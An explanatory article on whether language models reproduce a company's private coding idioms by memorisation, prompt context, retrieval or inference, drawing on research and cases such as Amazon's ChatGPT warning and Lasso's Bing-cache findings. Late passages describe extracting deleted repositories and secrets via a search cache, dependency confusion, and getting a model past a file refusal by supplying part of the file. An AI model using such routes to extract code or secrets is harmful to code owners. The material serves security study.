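# Can language models reproduce the idioms of private code they were never shown?

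## What a match with private code could mean

Large language models generate text, including computer code, by predicting what comes next. Engineers who use them at work sometimes notice that a model's output follows their company's own unpublished conventions. An Amazon lawyer warned colleagues about such resemblances in January 2023. Sometimes the match occurs because the company's code was in the training data, but it can also come about in several other ways, and the output usually looks the same in each case.

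A hypothetical payments company prefixes names in its internal code with LDG, for its ledger system. One of its engineers asks a public model for a C++ helper function that loads a settlement file. The answer wraps each call that might fail in `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR`, a macro (a short name that the compiler expands into longer code) that the company wrote years ago. The function is named `settlement_file_load`, following the company's rule that the object comes first and the verb last. It logs failures as component, severity, trace number and message, separated by vertical bars, in the order the company's monitoring software is built to read. The company has published none of this, so the engineer concludes that the model was trained on the company's repository.

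### How a model comes to write code

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A long name such as `settlement_file_load` splits into several. Given some text, the model uses billions of numbers called weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each point in a vast collection of documents and code, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Developers usually then train the model on example answers and on tasks such as programming problems, where code that passes its tests earns a reward.

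A trained model writes a function one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The text at each step includes the request, any files or search results the coding tool has attached, and everything generated so far. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same request can produce the house macro in one run and an ordinary `if` statement in another.

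The model generates code from its weights and has no copy of its training files to consult. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that the weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training data. For some passages, these relationships are strong enough that the model can generate the passage again, which researchers call memorisation. Lemley and Cooper distinguish this from extraction, which means getting the passage out. A model may have memorised text that nobody has yet found a prompt to extract.

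A *private idiom* is a recurring way of naming, structuring or calling code that one organisation uses internally and has not published. Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI models on Microsoft's proprietary code in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*. They list naming standards, coding conventions and proprietary APIs (the calls through which one piece of software uses another) as the usual elements of such idioms. *Memorisation* means producing particular content because it was in the training data. *Inference* means producing content by extending patterns learned from other material or read in the prompt. Engineers also use "inference" in a separate sense, to mean running a model.

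A model has memorised a passage only if it reproduces the passage because it was trained on it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1000. The sequence may well be in a model's training data, but a model that had never seen it in full could also recite it correctly. The paper's second example is an English speaker and a German speaker who learn the same German paragraph by heart. The German speaker needs less rote learning, because knowing the grammar and vocabulary makes the next word easier to predict. A model trained on a lot of C++ has the same advantage with a company's C++. Only the parts it can't predict from the language and common practice have to come from somewhere else. Researchers isolate those parts by comparing models trained with and without the passage,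 a measure known as counterfactual memorisation.

A single function can contain both. The model might have memorised a macro's name and inferred where to put it.

### Style, names, text and behaviour

When engineers say that generated code "matches ours", they may mean its style, its names, its exact text or what it does when it runs.

Of these, a match in style is the weakest evidence. A function name puts its verb either first or last, so a model with no exposure to the company's code will often match the company's order. Several unusual choices together would be stronger evidence, but conventions tend to be adopted together. A team that borrows its naming from one programming tradition often borrows its error handling from it too.

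Names carry more information, but their parts should be considered separately. TensorFlow, Google's public machine-learning library, has a macro called `TF_RETURN_IF_ERROR`. A model that was trained on that name and is given the prefix LDG in the request has all the parts it needs to form `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR`. If the company had called its macro `LDG_HERON`, a match would be much harder to explain this way.

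The longer an exact match is, the less likely it is to be a coincidence. The probability of generating a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a model will reproduce a 20-token line word for word about 12% of the time, and a 200-token function less than once in a billion attempts. Some tools remove the randomness by always picking the most probable token, but the right token must then rank first at all 200 positions. That can easily happen with a standard licence header, but it should hardly ever happen with a page of business rules full of arbitrary constants unless the model has been shown the page before. The lack of an exact match does not rule out memorisation, because memorised code often comes out altered. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code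 models memorise licences, documentation, data structures and even unique snippets, mostly as near-copies.

Code can also behave like the original while looking nothing like it. Researchers sort duplicated code, or clones, into four types: identical apart from spacing and comments; identical apart from renamed variables; with some statements changed; and written differently but doing the same job. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, had AI agents run original and generated functions on the same inputs and compare the results. In one case, a model trained on a function with fixed values for particular cities reproduced its logic in a completely reorganised form that agreed with the original on 80% of the test inputs. For the largest model in the study, comparing the wording missed 92.2% of the functions that this test flagged.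 Of the functions flagged by wording, 66.9% did not do the same thing as the original, because the shared text was boilerplate or comments. An engineer who recognises a function by eye is also comparing wording, and so can miss a function that behaves like the original or flag one that doesn't.

### Routes to a match

**The code was in the training data.** Private code can get there without a leak. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on what users of the individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, type and receive, unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lists inputs, outputs, code snippets and associated context, and exempts the Business and Enterprise plans. One employee with a personal subscription can therefore expose an employer's code. Apparently to reduce this risk, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot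 Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal plans with institutional code unless the user has switched training off and obtained written approval. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that the data may go to Microsoft but not to third-party model providers, so GitHub's policy cannot explain a match in another developer's model. Nor can it explain a match in any model trained before the change.

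Companies also sell code. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) describes a market in the repositories of failed startups, where SimpleClosure, a firm that winds companies down, had handled more than 150 deals by October 2026. Bomey's *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that Google agreed to buy internal data in the airline's bankruptcy and meant to use it to improve its products and AI models. SmarterArticles says the archive includes about 30 million lines of code. Such a sale could include code belonging to a company that is still trading, if the failed firm was a supplier that had kept a copy.

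**Similar code was in the training data.** Large companies publish a good deal of material that their engineers think of as internal, such as open-sourced components, software development kits for customers, style guides, and slides from conference talks. Former staff also carry their coding habits into public projects. Ahmed and colleagues had to check their Microsoft sample by hand because some of the company's products contain open-source software and others have parts of their source code publicly available. If the search finds the idiom itself, the idiom was never private.

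**The prompt showed part of the private code.** If the engineer in the constructed case had pasted in a type called `LdgStatus` to explain what the function should return, the prompt would have contained the prefix. People forget such details, and often never see them, because coding assistants attach open files and other context automatically.

**The model may have looked up the idiom.** Many assistants search a repository, internal documentation or the web before they answer, and an engineer who reads only the final function may not see that search. If the model took the log format from a logging guide it had just read, it neither memorised nor inferred the format.

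**The model inferred it from general practice.** This happens more often than many engineers expect. Ahmed and colleagues removed random lines from proprietary C# functions that the models could not have trained on. Code-Davinci-002, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, restored 25% of the lines exactly. Many of those lines were presumably routine, and a distinctive macro would be harder to reproduce. Meeus and colleagues found similar matches in whole functions. Their model reproduced 1.2% of the sampled functions from a collection of Python code almost word for word before training on that collection, and 1.6% afterward. They attributed the earlier matches either to near-identical code elsewhere in the training data or to boilerplate that was predictable from context. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is correct.

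**The match was chance, and nobody counted the misses.** If 500 engineers each make 20 requests a day, and a house convention appears by chance in one answer out of a hundred, there will be 100 matches a day. Somebody will take a screenshot of a striking one, but nobody will report the 9,900 answers that ignored the convention. A rate of one in a hundred would need explaining if the convention were a long arbitrary string, but not if it were just a word order.

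### Three meanings of "never shown"

If someone says a model was never shown some code, they may mean that the code was not in the training data, that it was not in the prompt, or that the model could not retrieve it with a tool. Each can be true while the others are false. For example, a model trained only on public code will still follow a private style guide someone pasted into the conversation, and a model in an empty chat with no tools may have trained on private code from last year's Copilot sessions.

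To claim that a model inferred something, one has to rule out all three kinds of showing, at least for the part of the output it supposedly inferred. The line-completion test on Microsoft's code rules out the training data about as firmly as anyone outside OpenAI could, but the models did see the preceding lines of each function. The test therefore shows that they could continue unseen code from a sample of it, which is a weaker result than producing a company's idioms with no sample. Both count as inference as defined here, but only producing the idioms with no sample would surprise the payments company.

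Ruling out training as the source of a match takes particular care, because an idiom recurs by definition. Even if one file was absent from the training data, the model could have learned the idiom from forty other files that use the same macro, or from a contractor's copy of the repository. The exclusion also has to cover every stage of training, including any later round on user sessions and any fine-tuning (extra training on a company's own code) that the employer commissioned.

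### What different evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log of the request, attached files and tool calls | Whether the prompt or a search supplied the idiom | Everything about training |
| The developer's training-data records | Whether the code was in the training data, if the records are complete | Whether its presence caused this output |
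| Search of public code, documents and talks | That a published relative exists, if one turns up | Whether an unfound relative exists |
| Many repeated requests, with misses counted | How often the model produces the idiom | Why it does so at that rate |
| A similar model trained without the code | How much the exposure added | Little, if the two models differ in nothing else |
| A random string planted in the code beforehand | That copying happened, if the string comes out | Whether the code was absent, if the string never appears |

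The engineer can usually check the logs, search public code and repeat the requests. But the developer holds the training records, and a company that suspects its code has already gone into a model can no longer plant a string to test that model. Outsiders have therefore devised tests that rely only on a model's behaviour and give likelihoods. For example, in *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a prompt and measure how sharply the answers get worse, on the theory that performance drops abruptly on memorised material. They acknowledge that a sharp drop can also mean the model never learned the underlying pattern properly. Asking the model where it got the macro is easier, but it generates its reply the same way it generated the function, with no list of training files to check.

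The payments company should check the logs first, since they can rule out two routes in an afternoon. Next, the engineer could open a fresh session with the tools switched off, describe the function without mentioning ledgers or pasting any company types, and send the request fifty times. If the answers keep `RETURN_IF_ERROR` but drop the LDG prefix, the prefix probably came from the original conversation and the rest from public C++. If LDG keeps appearing, the prompt and the search tool are ruled out, general practice doesn't explain those three letters, and the company should start asking who else has had a copy of its code.

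## Why unpublished code is partly predictable

The payments company's test assumes that a model can learn `RETURN_IF_ERROR` from public C++ but not `LDG`. Research on repetition in code supports this assumption. Most of that research predates today's language models, and the earliest studies predicted code simply by counting.

### Code repeats itself

A programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will almost always type `;i++){` next. Hindle, Barr and colleagues measured how much of a program is this predictable in *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012). They used n-gram models, which count how often each token follows the few tokens before it. In this older work, a token is usually a whole name or symbol. If three particular tokens occur in a row 100 times in the training code, and `i` comes next 90 of those times, the model gives `i` a probability of about 0.9 after those tokens.

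Researchers often convert such probabilities into bits of surprise, where an outcome with probability p has −log₂ p bits. A certain outcome has 0 bits, a coin toss has 1, and a one-in-eight chance has 3, so each extra bit halves the probability. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the surprise of a whole line is the sum of the surprises of its tokens.

For English text, Hindle and colleagues found an average surprise of just under 8 bits per token, even when the model used the previous nine words as context. For ten open-source Java projects, the average was much lower, in some cases under 2 bits. Two bits is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens, and eight bits to choosing among 256. The figures for code are low partly because each model was trained on 90% of a project's lines and tested on the other 10%, so its training data usually included other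 lines from the same file.

Two years earlier, Gabel and Su, in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, had imagined a programmer with a broken keyboard who can only copy and paste from existing code. They asked how much of a new project this programmer could assemble, and checked about 6,000 open-source projects against a collection of 420 million lines. They compared the exact text, and then compared it again with consistent placeholders in place of all the names. For the median C++ project, the share of code that they could find elsewhere was:

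| Length of the copied piece | With the original names | With placeholders for names |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens (about a line) | 54.5% | 97.9% |
| 20 tokens (about three lines) | 3.2% | 48.1% |
| 35 tokens (about five lines) | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 77 tokens (about eleven lines) | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Almost half of the three-line stretches in a typical project have a structure that somebody else has already written, but hardly any also use the same names. The results were similar for C and Java. So a model trained on public code has probably seen the structure of most short stretches of a private program. In 2010, stretches longer than about ten lines nearly always had a new structure. Current models train on far more code than Gabel and Su could search, so the share of code with a familiar structure would probably be higher today.

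### Names stay close to home

Java has a much simpler grammar than English, so Hindle and colleagues tested whether that alone explained the low surprise. They trained a model on one Java project and tested it on each of the other nine. The surprise was always higher than when they trained and tested on the same project. Each project had its own vocabulary and its own ways of looping, reading fields and calling methods.

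Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017) observe in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?* that developers invent new names all the time, use them repeatedly in one small region of the code, and may never use them anywhere else. In their example, a web application has separate folders for billing and shipping, and the best prediction after `customer.` depends on which folder the programmer is working in. The billing code usually continues with `bill` and the shipping code with `ship`, while in public Java a common continuation is `get`.

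In 2014 Tu and colleagues exploited this by adding a cache, a second n-gram model that counts only the local text. Hellendoorn and Devanbu extended the idea to nested levels, from the current file through its folder and parent folders to code outside the project, and gave nearer levels more weight. They then predicted each file with the rest of its project available. A model that lumped all the code together had an average surprise of 5.30 bits per token. Using the levels and the cache reduced this to 2.23 bits, which makes the right token about eight times as probable on average. Neighbouring files alone reduced it to 2.94 bits, which was better than the lumped model with a cache of the current file.

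Names that a model had never seen remained a problem. Many researchers had replaced rare names with a single "unknown" marker and counted predicting the marker as a success. Hellendoorn and Devanbu instead gave their neural networks a penalty of 17.63 bits for each such name, equivalent to picking at random from a list of about 200,000. The networks had a fixed vocabulary and could not write a name outside it, so a network of that kind could not have produced `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR` without seeing it in training, however obvious the name might seem to a programmer.

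Companies' private code shows the same locality. In 2015, Saraiva, Bird and Zimmermann, in *Products, Developers, and Milestones*, built n-gram models from the C# code of Microsoft Office. A model trained only on Word predicted new Word files with 11.84 bits of surprise per token, against 15.37 for a model trained on all of Office. Excel and PowerPoint code was also easier to predict with a model trained only on that application, though the gain for PowerPoint was only 0.58 bits. Even the five most active developers wrote somewhat differently from one application to another. A convention that an engineer attributes to the company may therefore belong to one team. The open file is often the best guide to that convention, and it is also the file a coding assistant is most likely to attach to the prompt.

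### What large models changed

*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) points out that developers can create any identifiers they like. According to Ahmed and colleagues, splitting names into fragments helped neural models handle new ones. A model no longer needs `LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR` in its vocabulary, because it can build the name from common pieces.

The prompt also replaced the cache. An n-gram model typically used only the previous few tokens, and Hellendoorn and Devanbu had to maintain separate counts for every folder. A large model can use whole files in its prompt with no change to its weights. It combines them with patterns learned from a vast amount of public code, so one model serves as both the general model and the local one.

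OpenAI has published a direct measurement of how well its models predict a company's internal code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for tracking AI progress by how well models predict text. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression, since a file takes fewer bits to store with the help of a model that predicts it better. OpenAI scored 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of data held out from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The score, log-perplexity, or average surprise per token, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year.

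overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. Some of that gain might come from familiarity with OpenAI's habits, because holding out one set of files doesn't exclude everything else the same engineers have written.

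An average also obscures which tokens are hard to predict. A 100-token function that averages 1 bit per token could have 90 tokens at 0.1 bits each and 10 at about 9 bits each. The easy tokens would be brackets, keywords and names the function has already used. The hard ones would include new names and constants, where private idioms are most distinctive.

### How a few lines give away a convention

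Suppose an engineer at the payments company has this function open:

```cpp
LdgStatus ledger_entry_post(const Entry& entry) {
  LdgDb db;
  LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR(ldg_db_open(&db, kLedgerPath));
  LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR(ldg_db_write(&db, entry));
  return ldg_db_close(&db);
}
```

Below it the engineer types a comment: "Read a gzip-compressed settlement file into memory." The coding assistant sends the file and the comment to an unexposed model, which writes:

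```cpp
LdgStatus settlement_file_read(const std::string& path,
                               std::string* out) {
  LdgGz gz;
  LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR(ldg_gz_open(&gz, path));
  LDG_RETURN_IF_ERROR(ldg_gz_read(&gz, out));
  return ldg_gz_close(&gz);
}
```

The company does have a private wrapper around zlib, a widely used public compression library, with functions named `ldg_gz_open`, `ldg_gz_read` and `ldg_gz_close`. None of these names appeared in the prompt, so to the engineer this looks like a leak.

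The model could have built every part of the answer from the code and comment it was shown. The answer begins with `LdgStatus` because the function above does. The comment supplies the words "settlement", "file" and "read", and the model only has to arrange them like the visible name `ledger_entry_post`, with the thing first and the action last.

The wording of a request strongly affects human programmers too. In *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues asked bilingual participants to name parts of a program for credit-card rewards. When the English description used the word "benefit", almost everyone included it in the name. Participants who read the description in Hebrew chose a range of words, including "treat", "gift" and "bonus". Likewise, an engineer who describes a task in the company's own vocabulary is giving the model part of the name.

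The error handling also comes from the visible function, which wraps every call except the last in the macro and returns the last call's result directly. One example makes this pattern probable, though it can't show whether the unwrapped last call is a rule or an accident. A second example would make the pattern more probable.

The model needs one more step to predict the three zlib names. The visible calls consist of `ldg_`, a short label for the resource, and a verb. In public C code, programs that read compressed files call zlib's `gzopen`, `gzread` and `gzclose`. The model replaces `db` with `gz` and keeps the rest of the pattern. Whoever wrote the company's wrapper years ago probably arrived at these names by the same reasoning.

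The model can follow these rules without formulating them. Later functions in its training files usually resemble earlier ones, so training raised the probability of continuations that keep a pattern going. Ahmed and colleagues found that examples in the prompt could improve some of their results on Microsoft's private code, again without changing the weights.

The model may also have copied a bug. If `ldg_db_write` fails, the macro immediately returns from the function, and the database stays open unless the `LdgDb` type closes it automatically. The generated function has the same weakness with its compressed file. People often treat a shared mistake as a sign of copying, and it is one here, with the prompt as the source.

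### Guessing a name and guessing a key

Programmers agree on names less often than this example might suggest. Feitelson and colleagues asked students and professional developers to name things in short programming scenarios. In the median case, the probability that two of them would choose the same name was 6.9%. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) reported 4.9% for a variant of the experiment. Agreement varied with what was being named. For a variable holding an elevator's current location, 17 of 40 participants chose the same name, but for the requested floor they gave 27 different names.

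A house convention removes much of this disagreement. According to Feitelson and colleagues, a developer names something by choosing which concepts to include, picking a word for each, and combining the words. The payments company's rule about verbs largely determines the word order, and its usual vocabulary determines many of the words. With a few names from the codebase in its prompt, a model mainly has to guess the concepts.

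Suppose the company has another internal function, `settlement_batch_reconcile`, and an engineer asks an unexposed model for a function that matches up a day's settlements. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to `settlement` as the first part of the name, 0.25 to `batch` after `settlement`, and 0.1 to `reconcile` after `settlement_batch`. The probability of the whole name is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1/80. The three parts carry 1, 2 and 3.3 bits of information, or 6.3 bits in total.

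Suppose the same codebase also contains an access key made of 32 random hexadecimal digits. Each digit has 16 equally likely values and takes 4 bits to encode, so the key takes 128 bits. Knowing 31 of the digits doesn't help predict the last one, and neither does skill at programming.

A 6.3-bit name, which has a 1 in 80 chance of appearing on each try, will probably turn up if someone repeats the request often enough. If the tries are independent, the chance of producing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (79/80)ⁿ, or about 50% after 55 tries and 95% after 240. A small team could make 240 tries in a morning. The key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer making a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 780 billion of finding it.

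Asking repeatedly helps little with a tool that always picks the most probable token, because the answer will tend to be the same each time. The person reading the answers also has to recognise the name. Among 240 answers, an outsider would see many plausible names and couldn't tell which one the company uses unless they had a way to check, such as an error message that changes when a function exists. The company's engineers recognise it immediately, which helps to explain why a lucky guess can feel like a disclosure.

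The number of bits needed to encode a string depends on the model and the prompt as well as on the string. Three random capital letters take 14.1 bits. `LDG` takes fewer if the request mentions ledgers, and almost none if the open file is full of `LDG` names. If the key takes 128 bits under one model and 3 under another, with the same prompt and no access to the key through a tool, the second model was almost certainly trained on it.

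### When the rule is predictable and the choice is arbitrary

A model can infer a convention but not necessarily the choices a developer made within it. Suppose the company's real `ldg_gz_read` takes a third argument, the maximum number of bytes to unpack, and an engineer set the limit at 48 megabytes after an outage. A good model might predict that a limit exists, because careful programmers guard against files that expand enormously, but it has no particular reason to predict 48 megabytes. The function the model wrote earlier has the right name but lacks this argument, so it won't compile.

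Some parts of a name are also more predictable than others. Alpern, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, studied why developers name the same thing differently. They classify concepts in a name as universal when developers agree on them, alternative when developers take different views of the thing, and optional when developers disagree about whether to mention the concept at all. Universal concepts should be the easiest for a model to guess. Alternative and optional ones depend on one developer's choice, which a style guide often won't settle.

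IBM researchers observed this limit in a real private codebase, a database program of about 13 million lines of C and C++. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes one logging call from the program. The call needs several fixed arguments, including a severity level, and then a list of variables to record, enclosed by a begin marker and an end marker. Given the whole file up to the call, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, correctly supplied three of the required arguments and one of the variables, but left out the markers and the severity level. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B put its required arguments in the wrong order.

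Finkler and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model on the same codebase, keeping the test files out of its training data. They found that code within a file was more alike than code in different files, so training on parts of a test file would have inflated the scores. The model wrote the call in the house style, with both markers, usable values for all the required arguments, and three of the four variables. But it used the level for an ordinary error where the developer had chosen "severe". Finkler and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably predict such discretionary choices unless the prompt specifies them.

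The GPT-OSS models are well behind the best current ones, and a stronger model would probably recover more of the call's format from the file. It would do better on the severity level only if the surrounding code hinted at the developer's choice. IBM's model learned the idiom from training on the rest of the codebase, but that training didn't reveal what this call contained.

Arbitrary choices are not always hard to guess, however. If a logging system has five severity levels, a random guess is right one time in five, so the choice of level carries only 2.3 bits of information. The payments company's log format has four fields, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Their order carries at most 4.6 bits, and probably fewer, because many logs put the message last. A match on either choice would be very weak evidence of where the model got it.

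Small choices become informative when there are many of them and they are independent. Suppose the company has a table that assigns one of four severity levels to each of 12 error codes, and neither the codes nor common practice hint at the assignments. Each entry contains 2 bits of information and the whole table contains 24, so the chance of guessing it all correctly is about one in 17 million. If a model produced the full table in an empty chat with its tools switched off, inference would be a poor explanation.

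## Companies that recognised their own code

Companies that find their own material in a model's output rarely publish anything as specific as a table of error codes. The most widely quoted report, from Amazon, includes no code. In the most thoroughly investigated report, from the security firm Lasso, the assistant had apparently fetched the code from a search engine's cache of old web pages.

### Amazon's warning about ChatGPT

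In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Amazon employees asked in an internal Slack channel whether they could use it for work. A senior company lawyer told them not to give it confidential information, including code they were working on. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a screenshot in which the lawyer explained that OpenAI might train a later version on what employees typed, and that some output already "closely matches existing material".

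The lawyer did not describe the material, which could have been code, a document or an answer to a customer. Amazon did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, and the story contains no example that an outsider could compare with the original.

The dates make staff prompts an unlikely source. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022). Amazon staff did not yet have access to ChatGPT at that point, so they could not have pasted code into it. AIwire (2022) reports that OpenAI described the training data as text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo*, the documentation for a later model in the series, lists a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021.

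OpenAI then fine-tuned the model for conversation before the public launch. Human trainers wrote example dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the data from InstructGPT, an earlier model. Trainers also ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to reward the model for better ones.

Only an update after the launch could have included what Amazon's staff typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list one on 15 December 2022 and the next on 9 January 2023. If the lawyer wrote in December, only the first could matter. OpenAI would have had to collect users' conversations, train on them and release the result in about two weeks, and the lawyer would have had to see the output after that. The notes don't list the data used for the update, but ChatGPT had passed a million users in its first week, so a particular Amazon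 passage would have been a tiny part of any such data. Training on what staff typed is therefore a possible but unlikely explanation for what the lawyer saw.

ChatGPT could not have looked the material up either, because OpenAI did not introduce web browsing until 2023. The remaining possible sources are the prompt, related material in the older training data, and ordinary inference.

The resemblance may well have come from the prompt. According to Business Insider, some Amazon employees were already asking ChatGPT to improve internal code. An improved version of a function usually keeps most of its names and structure, so it will closely match the existing code even if the model had never encountered that code before the prompt. Someone who saw only the answer, perhaps in a forwarded screenshot, could not tell whether the prompt had contained the code.

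Public Amazon material is another possible source of the resemblance. One employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, said a small internal group had found ChatGPT good at answering AWS support questions and at writing training material for an AWS certification exam. AWS publishes extensive customer documentation. Its internal support notes presumably use the same facts and terms, so an answer based on the public documentation could easily resemble those notes.

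Gizmodo's *Amazon Warns Employees to Beware of ChatGPT* argued that Amazon was "probably right" about ChatGPT obtaining its data, because ChatGPT had correctly answered some of the company's interview questions for a coding job. But a good programmer can answer a fair interview question without having seen Amazon's files. A correct answer would suggest exposure only if it also reproduced something arbitrary, such as a mistake in Amazon's reference solution.

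The lawyer's advice was sensible whatever had caused the resemblance, because it concerned future models and OpenAI's terms allowed it to use what people typed. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, likewise asked whether people might be able to extract corporate information after a few months of widespread use. Amazon later made the advice formal. Benzinga's *Amazon issues warning to employees over third party AI tools* reports that internal documents strictly prohibit using outside generative AI for confidential work. The ban shows that Amazon took the risk seriously, but gives no further detail of what the lawyer saw. The Amazon report is very weak evidence that a model can reproduce private code.

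### Lasso and the cached repositories

In August 2024, a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security products for generative AI, looked for the repository in question and found that it had once been public (*Wayback Copilot*, 2025). GitHub now returned a "page not found" error, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still listed the pages.

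The researchers then asked ChatGPT about the repository repeatedly. ChatGPT replied each time that it had no direct access to the files, and offered hypothetical content based on the repository's name. Such content can look convincing, because most programmers, and a model too, could guess several of the folders in a repository called `settlement-ledger-api`. However, Lasso was relying partly on ChatGPT's account of itself, and its post doesn't mention comparing the invented files with the real ones. ChatGPT also used Bing for its searches, so the listing may have supplied a few true details.

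Next, Lasso searched Bing for its own repositories and found one that was supposed to be private. An internal review confirmed that somebody had briefly made it public by mistake. ChatGPT's answers sometimes indicated that the repository existed but never included its contents. Microsoft Copilot, a general chat assistant that is separate from GitHub Copilot, returned actual data from the period when the repository was public.

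Lasso concluded that Copilot was reading Bing's cache, where Bing saves copies of the web pages it indexes. The contrast with ChatGPT supports this, because Microsoft Copilot also ran on OpenAI models at the time. If the repository had been in the models' weights, ChatGPT would probably have had some chance of reproducing it too. In its reply to Lasso, Microsoft also treated the behaviour as a caching issue. So Copilot retrieved the code, and we can't infer from this case what the model had memorised. The code was not strictly unpublished either, since anyone could have copied it while it was public.

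Lasso then measured how common the problem was. It used a public archive of GitHub activity to list organisations' repositories that had been public at any point in 2024. It tried to open each one on GitHub and treated a "page not found" error as a sign that the owner had deleted it or made it private. For each missing repository, it searched Bing for cached pages and scanned them for access keys and the names of internal software packages.

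Lasso extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, among them Microsoft, Google, IBM, PayPal and Tencent. The data included more than 300 private tokens, keys and other secrets, and the names of more than 100 internal packages that might be open to dependency confusion. In this attack, someone who knows only a private package's name publishes a malicious package under that name and waits for a company's tools to download it.

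Lasso counted 20,580 repositories from pages in Bing's cache, including some that their owners had deleted. Its post does not describe asking Copilot for all of them. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) reports that Amazon, which Lasso had listed, denied being affected, and that Lasso removed its references to AWS on legal advice but stood by the research.

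Lasso notified Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft classified the issue as "low severity" and called the caching behaviour "acceptable", but soon removed the links to cached pages from Bing's search results. TechCrunch dates this change to December 2024, while according to Lasso's press release (2025), Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January 2025. The change kept people out of the cache, but Copilot could still use it. Lasso then asked Copilot about a repository, no longer on GitHub, that had held a tool for bypassing the safety controls on Microsoft's cloud AI, and Copilot returned the contents of one of the repository's files.

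The payments company could use Lasso's method. If the public archive shows activity for a repository that should always have been private, the repository was public for a time, and search engines, AI developers or anyone else could have copied it then. Finding no activity wouldn't rule out a leak somewhere other than GitHub.

### Matches that other people could check

Accounts detailed enough for outsiders to check tend to involve public code, because the owner can print it next to the model's output. In 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained that GitHub Copilot was producing large chunks of his copyrighted code without attribution. According to DevClass, he typed a comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose (swapping the rows and columns of a table that is mostly zeros), and Copilot's top suggestion closely matched his code, including his comments. Alex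 Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "similar, but different".

A matching comment is usually stronger evidence than a matching algorithm, because there are only a few sensible ways to transpose a sparse matrix but many ways to describe one of the steps in English. Plagiarism Today's *The Ethical and Legal Challenges of GitHub Copilot* gives a slightly different prompt, which also included `cs_`, the prefix Davis uses for his function names. If that version is right, the prompt supplied the prefix but not the comments. Plagiarism Today also reports that another developer got the same result, which makes it less likely that Copilot was reading files on Davis's computer.

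Davis had published the code as open source, and popular open-source functions are often copied into many other projects. A model could have learned this one from his repository or from somebody else's copy. An earlier GitHub study (2021) found that when Copilot quoted its training code, it mostly quoted snippets that appeared in many files. Private code in a single repository lacks that repetition, so Davis's case is a poor guide to how often a model would reproduce private code.

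GitHub has since added a feature that compares a Copilot suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. GitHub's *Code referencing* states that matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions. The feature does not search private repositories, so a company can't use it to look for its own private code. But if a suggestion looks suspicious, a match would show that similar code is public.

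Adafruit, an electronics company that publishes much of its code, has tested whether open-weight models can reproduce its files. AI Productivity reports that Adafruit's managing director, Phillip Torrone, published the results of 332 attempts. GPT-OSS-120B refused about 60% of the time when the prompt asked for a file by name, but complied every time when the prompt contained the first 40% of the same file and asked the model to continue. A company that asks a model for a private file and gets a refusal has therefore learned very little about what the model can reproduce. Getting an answer doesn't prove memorisation either, since a model can infer a lot from 40% of a file.

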